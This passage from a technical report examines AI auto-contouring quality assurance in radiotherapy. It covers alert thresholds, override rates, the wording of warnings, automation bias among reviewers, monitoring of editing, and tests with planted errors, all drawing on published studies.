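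The margin errors show why the choice of check can matter more than the limit. In one patient, staff forgot the larger margins that some targets needed. The PTV shrank by 21%, which was within the 30% limit, but the CTV inside it had grown by 16%, and a PTV should not shrink when its CTV grows. In two other sessions, staff edited the CTV but the PTV did not change. No limit on volume change, however strict, would flag an unchanged PTV, but a rule that compares changes in the two volumes could.

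The program adds up points for each warning and displays a traffic light, which is orange for 1 to 9 points and red above that. A change in volume of more than 30% scores 3 points, so at least 143 acceptable plans, or 40% of the total, must have shown orange or red. Rippke and colleagues intended the light to be red for every plan that was unsafe to treat. But under their published weights, a gap in a contour scores only 5 points and an inconsistent target volume only 2, so a deleted slice in the tumour contour could produce the same orange light as a harmless change in the bowel.

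### Where to set the threshold

False alarms are common even with an accurate check, because most contours are right. Suppose a program checks 1,000 contours, of which 5% are wrong, and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the 50 wrong contours and misses 5. It also flags 10% of the 950 correct ones, which makes 95 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true is

45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

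A reviewer who opens an alert will therefore find nothing wrong about two times out of three.

Most models give each contour a suspicion score, and the clinic sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more errors. The table shows this trade-off for the same program, assuming that the scores of correct and wrong contours follow bell curves of equal width. It also assumes one minute to handle each alert and five contours per session, so 1,000 contours make 200 sessions.

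| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed errors | Minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 69.5% | 49 | 290 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 0.7 |
| High | 69.5% | 98% | 35 | 19 | 15 | 0.3 |

The high threshold saves less than half a minute per session compared with the middle one, but misses ten more errors over the 200 sessions. That trade-off would be poor for the target in a five-session course but reasonable for a thigh bone far from the beam, and a clinic can set a different threshold for each structure. At the low threshold, only one alert in seven identifies a real error, so reviewers may stop giving each alert a full minute, even though 1.7 minutes of checking seems manageable.

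Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for adaptive prostate treatment on an MRI-guided machine. The checker labels each slice of a contour "acceptable" or "revision required" in about 13 milliseconds. It was right 93.9% of the time in a test where half of the slices were wrong. If the checker were equally accurate on right and wrong slices, about 94% of its alerts in that test would be true, but in a clinic where 5% of slices were wrong, 45% of its alerts would be true.

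Checking slice by slice increases false alarms. The rectum covered about 25 slices per patient in the test set. If the checker had a 6.1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct slice, independently of the others, it would flag at least one slice in 79% of patients whose rectum contours were entirely correct. False alarms on neighbouring slices are probably correlated, which would lower that figure.

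Yan and colleagues propose that a clinic first choose the sensitivity it needs, such as 98%, and then use past cases to find how confident the model must be to achieve it. Clinicians would review every contour below that confidence level. This is a sensible way to set a threshold if the past cases resemble the clinic's own. The team made its wrong contours by shifting, shrinking, enlarging or roughening approved ones by up to about 6 mm, and software may fail in other ways. Nobody has yet used the checker on patients during treatment.

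When an automatic check is set to catch nearly every fault, reviewers can skip few contours. In *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on contours from 100 patients, after deliberately altering most of the contours. They counted a contour as faulty if it changed certain dose measurements by more than 20%, or if those measurements were inconsistent with one another. With the threshold set for 99% sensitivity, the model caught 98.7% of faulty contours. After the team fixed a flaw in how the model handled empty contours, reviewers could skip only 17% of all contours. A different model might do better, but a clinic that wants to miss almost no faults probably won't save much time.

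### When error detection saves time

An alert can save time if it lets the reviewer skip scan slices where the organ outlines are probably right. Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (*Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, 2024) tested this idea at Delft University of Technology with a computer simulation based on scans from 42 head and neck cancer patients. The simulated clinician reviewed the outlines of six organs and corrected any errors. Examining a slice took an average of 4.2 seconds, and edits took additional time.

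The team compared three ways of working. In the first, the clinician went through every slice in order. In the second, the software led the clinician straight to the faulty slices, starting with the worst. In the third, the clinician saw only slices where the highest dose exceeded the organ's limit. Because jumping between distant slices may disorient the clinician, the team ran the second and third again with four extra seconds per slice.

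| Way of working | Slices examined | Errors reached | Total time | Total time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice in order | 140 | 100% | 1,036 s | |
| Faulty slices only | 98 | 100% | 855 s | 1,233 s |
| High-dose slices only | 96 | 68% | 659 s | 1,031 s |

Going straight to the faulty slices saved three minutes if each slice took the usual time to examine, but added more than three minutes if each took four seconds longer. The break-even point between these results is about 1.9 extra seconds per slice. Even this is optimistic, because the simulated software located every error exactly. A real detector would also flag some correct slices and miss some faulty ones.

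The high-dose method was faster partly because it left nearly a third of the errors uncorrected. It corrected only 20% of the errors in the brainstem. Errors in low-dose areas may do no harm, but Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues did not calculate their effect on the dose.

Before the simulation, an oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist tried a prototype on past patients, with five minutes for each task. Both found the suggested order tiring to follow. The oncologist objected that "jumping between slices is not logical", and the technologist kept going back to examining the slices in sequence. Two people can't show how clinicians in general would react, but their difficulty makes the extra seconds plausible. Chaves-de-Plaza and colleagues suggest presenting groups of neighbouring slices so the reviewer can keep a sense of the organ's shape.

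### How often clinicians override alerts

Hospitals have much more experience with warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that might harm the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of these alerts. Studies of single hospitals found similar rates. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), prescribers observed on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

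Clinicians are often right to override an alert, for example when it warns against combining two drugs that the patient has already taken together safely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. In the example of 1,000 contours, a perfect reviewer would override 68% of the alerts. We therefore can't tell from a high override rate whether reviewers are careless or the alerts are poor.

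*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit that makes clinicians overlook true warnings that could prevent harm.

Doctors respond to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode it in 882 of 2,361 cases (37%). They overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 times (4%) in the other 949 cases. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that doctors heed a warning when it contains new information.

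A contour alert may have an advantage over a drug alert, because the reviewer can see on the scan within seconds whether the edge is wrong. But unlike a drug alert, a contour alert during adaptive treatment keeps the patient lying on the treatment couch. Measured override rates for these alerts would be more useful than either comparison.

### When to warn

A value is easiest to correct before other work depends on it. Court and colleagues found that physicists were very unreliable at finding wrong margins, so they ranked changes to data entry first among their proposals. The first change is to fill in each clinic's standard margins by default, and the second is to warn users, as they change those margins, that margin errors are hard to catch later. They are building both into the Radiation Planning Assistant. They ranked checklists, automatic verification, training and warnings in the user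 guide lower. The proposals and their order came from a discussion among the participants, and nobody has tested whether they reduce errors.

Defaults should work well where nearly every patient has the same margins. They would work less well in Heidelberg, where staff choose margins for each patient and a target that the machine does not track needs a larger one. Staff would get a warning when they correctly enlarged the default, but not when they forgot to. A better rule there might be to ask staff for confirmation whenever an untracked target has the standard margin.

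Automatic verification needs a tolerance for the small differences between planning systems. With a tolerance of 1 mm, a program would still catch a 3 mm margin that should have been 6 mm, but it would not reliably catch a 1 mm error.

During the session, a contour warning is most useful before the software computes the plan. The Heidelberg program runs once the physician is satisfied with the plan. This timing adds no delay when the program finds no errors, but if it finds a deleted slice, the team has to correct the contour and plan again. Checks for gaps and inconsistent volumes do not need a finished plan, so they could run as soon as someone approves the contours. On Ethos, which restarts its computation after a correction, an early warning would save several minutes.

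A warning can also come too soon. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about unverified medication lists that appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Similarly, a check that compares the CTV with the PTV while the oncologist is still drawing would report a mismatch that she was about to fix.

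### How to word a warning

The wording of advice can change how people use it, as Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) found in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

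Some participants received no AI advice. Others saw advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For some, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police more often when the man was African-American or Muslim.

Clinicians who received no advice showed no detectable bias. Among those who received instructions from the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Among those who received descriptions from the same model, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1.

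Adam and colleagues also measured how closely clinicians followed the model. When the biased model instructed them to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the odds ratio was 0.87, and the flag had no detectable effect. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

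Descriptive wording may also weaken good advice. With the unbiased model, the ratio was 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for descriptions, although that difference could be due to chance. If a clinic words its contour alerts as descriptions, reviewers might therefore ignore more of both the false alerts and the true ones. This would be worthwhile if most of the alerts were false and reviewers could easily check them against the scan.

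An alert about a contour could give an instruction, such as "extend the bladder 6 mm forwards", or a description, such as "the bladder contour stops 6 mm short of the visible wall on slices 14 to 17". The description also shows the reviewer where to look and leaves her to decide where the edge belongs. An instruction that gives a distance could become a new anchor. But nobody has compared the two wordings in radiotherapy, and Adam's participants read short texts about a decision outside their usual work.

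Poly and colleagues recommend that each alert include the reason it appeared. In Heidelberg, a single orange light covers the whole plan, so the physicist learns only that something has changed and has to open the report to find out what.

### Whether to inform or block

Most of the checks described here inform the reviewer and let her continue. A blocking alert, or hard stop, prevents treatment until someone resolves the problem. Poly and colleagues mention hard stops as a possible way to reduce inappropriate overrides, if hospitals use them judiciously.

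A hard stop at the middle threshold in the example would hold up 95 correct contours to stop 45 wrong ones. In Heidelberg, blocking every plan with a gap in a contour would have delayed 53 sound plans to catch four faulty ones. Organs move during a delay, so a block can add risk to a session in which nothing was wrong. Hard stops during treatment therefore make sense mainly for checks that are almost never wrong, such as checking whether a plan belongs to another patient. In Heidelberg, staff may go ahead even after a red light once they have confirmed that everything is as intended.

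Blocking a plan is much less disruptive before the first session. Semeniuk and Wroe sent plans with errors back to the planners and reran the program until it found no errors, which took staff time but did not keep any patient waiting.

Some alerts require the reviewer to give a reason before dismissing them. Experience with drug alerts suggests that this adds little if the reasons become routine. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and a doctor can select it without planning to monitor anything. Compulsory questions also failed to stop a distracted therapist in Houston from approving faulty scans.

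### When no alert appears

An automatic check could make reviewers less careful with everything it does not flag. If a therapist sees no alert on the bladder contour, she may assume the contour is right and move on.

A reviewer would be partly justified in relying on the program when it gives no alert. In the example with the middle threshold, only five of the 860 contours without an alert are wrong, so the chance of an error is 0.6% for these contours, compared with 5% for all contours. Suppose a reviewer without the program finds 70% of the 50 errors and misses 15. If she instead corrects every error the program flags and never looks at the contours without alerts, she misses only five.

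A reviewer who finds 70% of contour errors on her own may do better or worse if she starts checking only the contours that a program flags. If there are 50 errors and the program finds 90% of them, she misses 5 instead of 15. If it finds only half, she misses 25, and patients are worse off than they were without the program. To improve on her unaided review, the program must find more than 70% of the errors, or more than 78% if she also dismisses one true alert in ten. Most contour checkers have been tested only on artificial errors, so a clinic cannot assume that its program exceeds these thresholds.

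Moon and colleagues found a case in which the lack of an alert was misleading. Of 3,968 archived head and neck contours from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, 1,167 were empty, meaning the software had drawn nothing although the organ was there. Two checking models passed all the empty contours, which made up about 76% of everything they passed. The models had learned to detect errors from signs such as a large difference in dose, and an empty contour has no dose to compare. The contours came from several stages in the training of the contouring software, so these figures do not show how often a finished product would fail this way.

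The team solved the problem with a simple rule that sent a person every contour the model could not measure. This removed all 544 such passes and changed no other decision. A stricter threshold would not have worked. In the team's separate test on 100 patients, empty contours had some of the lowest suspicion scores, so tightening the threshold sent good contours for review first.

There is less evidence on how people react when no alert appears. In Rosbach's experiment, pathologists were more confident in a wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, and a missing alert could similarly make clinicians more confident in a flawed plan. Semeniuk and Wroe worry that trainees who use their program from the first day will rely on it and not learn to check plans themselves, but they did not test this.

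Adam's experiment offers some evidence against the idea that a missing flag reassures clinicians. In the descriptive version, a missing flag meant that the model favoured medical help. If its absence had reassured clinicians, they should have called the police less often without a flag than with one. They did not do so with the biased model. They did with the unbiased model, but the ratio of 1.57 does not show whether the flag alarmed them or its absence reassured them. The two clinicians in the Delft study also kept looking through slices in their own order instead of trusting the software's priorities, although the program was new to them.

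A direct test would give reviewers contours with planted errors that the program had missed, and compare how many they found with the program switched on and off. Until someone runs that test, clinics can at least avoid displays that overstate what the program checked. A green tick beside the bladder could be read as meaning that the contour is right. It would be clearer to state that the program found no gaps but did not check the edge against the scan, so the reviewer knows to check the edge herself. The display should also mark any contour that the program could not assess, so that nobody mistakes it for one that passed.

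## Monitoring reviewers after the system is in use

Clinics tend to study their reviewers most closely at launch, when staff expect errors and supervisors are watching. *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning*, for example, covers the first 30 clinical cases of a program that contours pelvic organs on an MRI-guided machine. A year after launch, some of the original reviewers have left, and the others have seen hundreds of contours that needed no correction. The errors may also be different by then, just as the ranking of risks at Würzburg changed within a year.

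A tool's performance can also decline without anyone altering the software. Hobbis, Chen and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Performance Assessment of an AI-Based Auto-Segmentation Tool Using Statistical Process Control*, point out that a model learns from old data and then stays fixed, so its performance can drift when a clinic changes its imaging. Such a decline may go unreported because of "review fatigue", which the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes as users growing so familiar with a systematic error that they fail to report it as it becomes more common. For example, a therapist who has always had to extend the bladder contour by one slice may not report having to extend it by three.

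### What a clinic can record

Most adaptive clinics already have the data for four routine measures. The software stores the automatic and final contours and logs how long each step took, and staff document rejected plans and the results of later checks. However, each measure can change for harmless reasons.

| Measure | Change if reviewers become less careful | Other possible reasons for that change |
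|---|---|---|
| Amount of editing | Falls | Better software, or a decision to leave harmless errors |
| Review time | Falls | Practice, or easier patients |
| Plans rejected | Falls | Better plans |
| Errors found at the next check | Rises | A more thorough second check, or worse software |

Errors found at the next check are the closest measure of what reviewers miss, but they are too rare to give an early warning. In Amsterdam, offline feedback required staff to adjust the workflow after 6 of 280 therapist-led sessions, or about 2%. A clinic would need roughly 1,000 sessions before a change and 1,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The rejection rate can be even less informative. The first Amsterdam team chose the adapted plan in all 60 fractions, so its rejection rate was already zero and could not fall.

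Most monitoring projects track editing because it produces a measurement for every contour. Arjmandi and colleagues also recommend tracking how often staff correct contours, because a change in that rate can reveal a problem with the software or its users.

### The pilot in Cyprus

In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues monitored how four radiographers (called therapists earlier in this report) corrected automatic contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. The contours outlined organs at risk in the brain, head and neck, and other sites. The radiographers corrected them during planning before treatment, with no patient on the couch.

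The team compared each automatic contour with the version that staff approved, using the surface Dice similarity coefficient. Whereas the ordinary Dice coefficient compares volumes, this version measures how much of the two edges agree to within a set tolerance:

surface Dice = (surface of A within the tolerance of B + surface of B within the tolerance of A) / (total surface of A + total surface of B)

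A surface Dice score of 1 means that nobody moved any part of the edge by more than the tolerance. If a radiographer redraws a tenth of the surface well outside the tolerance, the score is about 0.9, whether she moved that part by 5 mm or 15 mm. Surface Dice measures how much of the contour someone changed, but not whether the change was large enough or in the right direction. The physicians in Essen left 70% of the error in place on average, but surface Dice would still have counted an edit wherever they moved the edge beyond the tolerance.

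In Cyprus, 13 of the 14 structures had higher scores in routine use than at commissioning (the testing before clinical use), which means staff were editing less. For the brain, three of the four radiographers corrected less than at commissioning, and the fourth corrected about the same amount. The team showed the radiographers interim results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which Doolan and colleagues interpret as a sign of reduced automation bias.

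The change is large, from altering about 5% of the surface to about a third of it, but ten days is very little data. If 400 patients were spread evenly over two years and four radiographers, each radiographer would have seen one or two patients in that time, or about three if the pilot lasted only a year. One patient with unusual anatomy could account for much of the change. The radiographer also knew that colleagues had just examined the figures, and people often change their behaviour for a while when they know someone is watching. The poster reports nothing beyond those ten days, so the effect may not have lasted.

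It is also unclear whether the heavier editing made the contours better, because the pilot compared final contours with automatic ones and had no independent reference. The commissioning figures came from an earlier study of five commercial systems, so some of the difference between commissioning and routine use could reflect different patients or working methods.

Two of the six authors, Djamal Boukerroui and Mark Gooding, work at Inpictura, the company that makes AIQUALIS, the monitoring program used in the pilot. Gooding also has a post at the University of Manchester. The other authors are at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus, European University Cyprus and the University of Surrey. PTW, which markets the program, promotes it in *AIQUALIS Software* as a way to detect automation bias and hosts the poster on its website. These interests are a good reason to look for results from teams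 that have no product to sell, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

### Why people edit less

In *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) used their own script to track editing in 1,255 patients over 18 months at Imperial College Healthcare in London, where about 40 people did the contouring. The average surface Dice, with a tolerance of 3 mm, rose from 0.87 to 0.97, and the share of contours that nobody edited rose from 21.5% to 40%.

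Known changes to three structures may explain some of those figures, which might otherwise suggest that the department had become complacent. Staff had changed their rules for contouring the top of the thigh bone to match the software and had set the software to enlarge the spinal cord contour by 1 mm, and the vendor had improved the contour of the heart and pulmonary artery. When the team left these three out, the average surface Dice stayed about the same throughout, but the share of unedited contours still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

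The combination suggests that most of the edits that disappeared were smaller than 3 mm. Staff told the auditors they had stopped making edits that would not affect the plan, such as those to parts of the spinal canal far from the target. This is a sensible way to save time, but a complacent reviewer might give the same explanation. Mason and colleagues do not know whether the change was deliberate or due to automation bias, but think it was probably both.

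A clinic can learn more about why reviewers are editing less by checking the software and the location of the edits than by tracking a single average. It can test whether the software has improved by running the current version on old scans and comparing the results with the contours stored from the earlier version. If they are the same, the software is not the reason for the drop in editing. The clinic can then check where editing has decreased. A reviewer who is deliberately ignoring harmless errors should make fewer edits far from the target but as many as before beside it, whereas one who has stopped looking should make fewer edits everywhere.

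*Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) used control charts, which plot a measurement over time and flag unusual values or trends. Of 150 charts for five dosimetrists (planning staff), 27 showed a decline in editing, possibly because of automation bias, though a few downward trends would appear by chance in that many charts. A dashboard for prostate contours, presented at ESTRO (2026), showed no trend over time, but clinicians differed in how they edited the thigh bone contours.

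Another abstract from ESTRO (2026) covers 33 months of use, in which most automatic contours stayed close to the clinicians' adjusted versions. It concludes that the software performs reliably, but the same result would appear if the clinicians had stopped correcting errors.

Heavy editing can be a warning sign, as light editing can. Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026), in *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, studied five radiographers at the Netherlands Cancer Institute who had contoured 195 head and neck patients. For each radiographer and organ, the researchers picked the contours with the least, the median and the most editing, and asked all five radiographers to judge them without knowing whose they were. The radiographer who edited the left parotid gland much less than the others received the lowest score for it: on average, 2.2 of the three contours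 were judged acceptable. Another radiographer edited the mouth cavity more than anyone else and also averaged 2.2 there. These scores are rough because there were only three contours per person and organ, and two of the authors are again from Inpictura. Still, the results are a reason not to treat more editing as the goal, which is how the Cyprus result could easily be read.

### What professional bodies recommend

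The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK professional body for clinical oncologists, recommends that clinics keep monitoring both the software and the people who use it. For the software, a clinic should keep a library of test scans, gradually add new cases to it, and rerun the system on the scans at least once a year and after any change to the imaging. The clinic should also keep the original automatic contours and report recurring errors to the manufacturer.

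The yearly test can give the same result every year while staff gradually stop correcting the software's contours, so it would not show whether reviewers had become less careful. Doolan and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring for this reason. For reviewers, the College recommends protected time, checklists, peer review and training about automation bias. It suggests that experienced staff contour some cases by hand to keep up their skills, and that new users practise on a local set of faulty contours. It also mentions introducing deliberate errors to assess bias, but does not say how many a test needs.

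The College extends these recommendations to online adaptive treatment, where it notes that time will be short. It does not set a level of editing that should trigger an investigation, which is reasonable because editing can be interpreted in such different ways.

Later guidance covers similar topics. *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill, Bernstein and 14 co-authors, 2026) gives consensus recommendations that run from choosing a model to monitoring it in use. Mason and colleagues also cite a 2024 guideline from ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine that includes quality assurance and testing after upgrades. These documents record what specialists consider good practice, but do not show how many errors monitoring prevents.

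### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A clinic can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting known errors in treatment plans, which editing statistics cannot show. The radiotherapy studies that planted errors, such as those in Houston, were one-off experiments. *OSAIRIS*, a hospital's report on introducing its own contouring software, describes another one-off experiment, which found anchoring when clinicians edited contours. A clinic could instead plant errors every few months to see whether its reviewers are getting worse at catching them.

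Tests with planted errors should use practice cases, either in an emulator or on copies of old scans. In a live session, a planted error could reach the patient if everyone missed it, and even if someone caught it, the patient would have to stay on the treatment couch while staff corrected it. As in the Houston experiments, the detection rate is only a rough guide to what reviewers do during treatment, though a realistic time limit and mostly correct contours would make the test conditions more similar.

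The errors should resemble ones the software makes, and audits are a good source of these. Over two months at Imperial, the program outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients. In *Know your model*, Nicholson, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2026) audited 4,291 contours in Dublin as the first step in assessing whether staff still knew their model's weaknesses three years after launch. They counted a dose difference of more than 10 Gy as a gross outlier.

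A reviewer who finds every planted error may still miss many real ones, because a short test can be passed by luck. If her true miss rate is m, the chance that she misses none of 30 errors is (1 − m)³⁰. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A reviewer who finds all 30 errors in a test could still be missing about one error in ten. To bring the upper 95% confidence limit on her miss rate below 5%, she would have to find all of 59 errors, and to bring it below 1%, all of 299. If she misses 3 of the 30, the 95% confidence interval for her miss rate runs from about 2% to 27%.

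Detecting a decline takes even more planted errors. Suppose a team found 90% of them last year and would find 80% now. Each year's test would need about 200 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. With 30 a year, the tests could reliably detect only a drop to about 60% or lower.

Reaching these numbers takes staff time. If one contour in ten is faulty and each case has five contours, 30 errors require 60 cases. At the Alabama clinic's average of 9.5 minutes for contour review, that is nine and a half hours per reviewer, or about 48 minutes a month over a year. Ten reviewers could split the cases, with three errors each, but this would measure the team's performance and reveal almost nothing about any one reviewer's. If nine reviewers found all their errors and the tenth found none, the team's miss rate would still be only 10%.

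The scoring should also record how much of each error remains after editing and how many correct contours the reviewers changed.

### Acting on the results

The simplest response is to show reviewers their own figures. The evidence that this works comes from one radiographer over ten days in the Cyprus pilot. A department with enough staff could test it properly by giving feedback to half of its reviewers first, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches several months later.

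Retraining is the obvious remedy for a reviewer who keeps missing the same kind of error. Mason and colleagues suggest regular training with examples from the audit, or requiring manual contours from time to time, but they tried neither. *Evaluation of therapeutic radiographer contouring for magnetic resonance image guided online adaptive* sought a pass mark for adaptive prostate treatment and found that target contours with a Dice coefficient above 0.9 gave acceptable plans. That threshold could help a clinic decide who is ready to work alone, but it is not evidence that retraining restores attention in someone who already knows how to contour. The monitoring studies did not test this either.

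Changing the software has better support. At Imperial, staff edited the spinal cord contour less after the program began enlarging it by 1 mm, and the heart contour improved after they complained to the vendor. These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group, but the link between the change and the result is direct. If every reviewer makes the same correction, fixing the software is usually better than relying on all of them to keep making it.

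An update can also introduce new errors. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends giving a retrained model a new version number and evaluating it in proportion to the change before anyone uses it on patients. It warns that new hardware or a different software library can alter the output even when the model hasn't changed. Vaassen and colleagues concluded in *Real world analysis of manual editing of deep learning contouring* (2022) that clinics need to analyse edits routinely, especially when their procedures or scan settings change.

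Commissioning contouring software again after an update takes time, and in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality of an Updated Deep*, Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) set out to design a shorter test that would be less of a burden on clinics. But a test with too few cases can miss rare errors. The College advises using at least 20 local cases per treatment protocol for initial commissioning. If an update introduced an error that affected one patient in 20, a test on 20 cases would contain no example of it 36% of the time.

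Reviewers also need a new test after an update, because their skill at finding the old version's errors may not carry over to the new version's. The clinic has to restart its editing record too, since a drop in editing between versions could come from a change in the software or in the staff. To do this, it needs to know which version drew each contour. The College warns that this information can be lost when files move between radiotherapy systems, and recommends archiving the original files.
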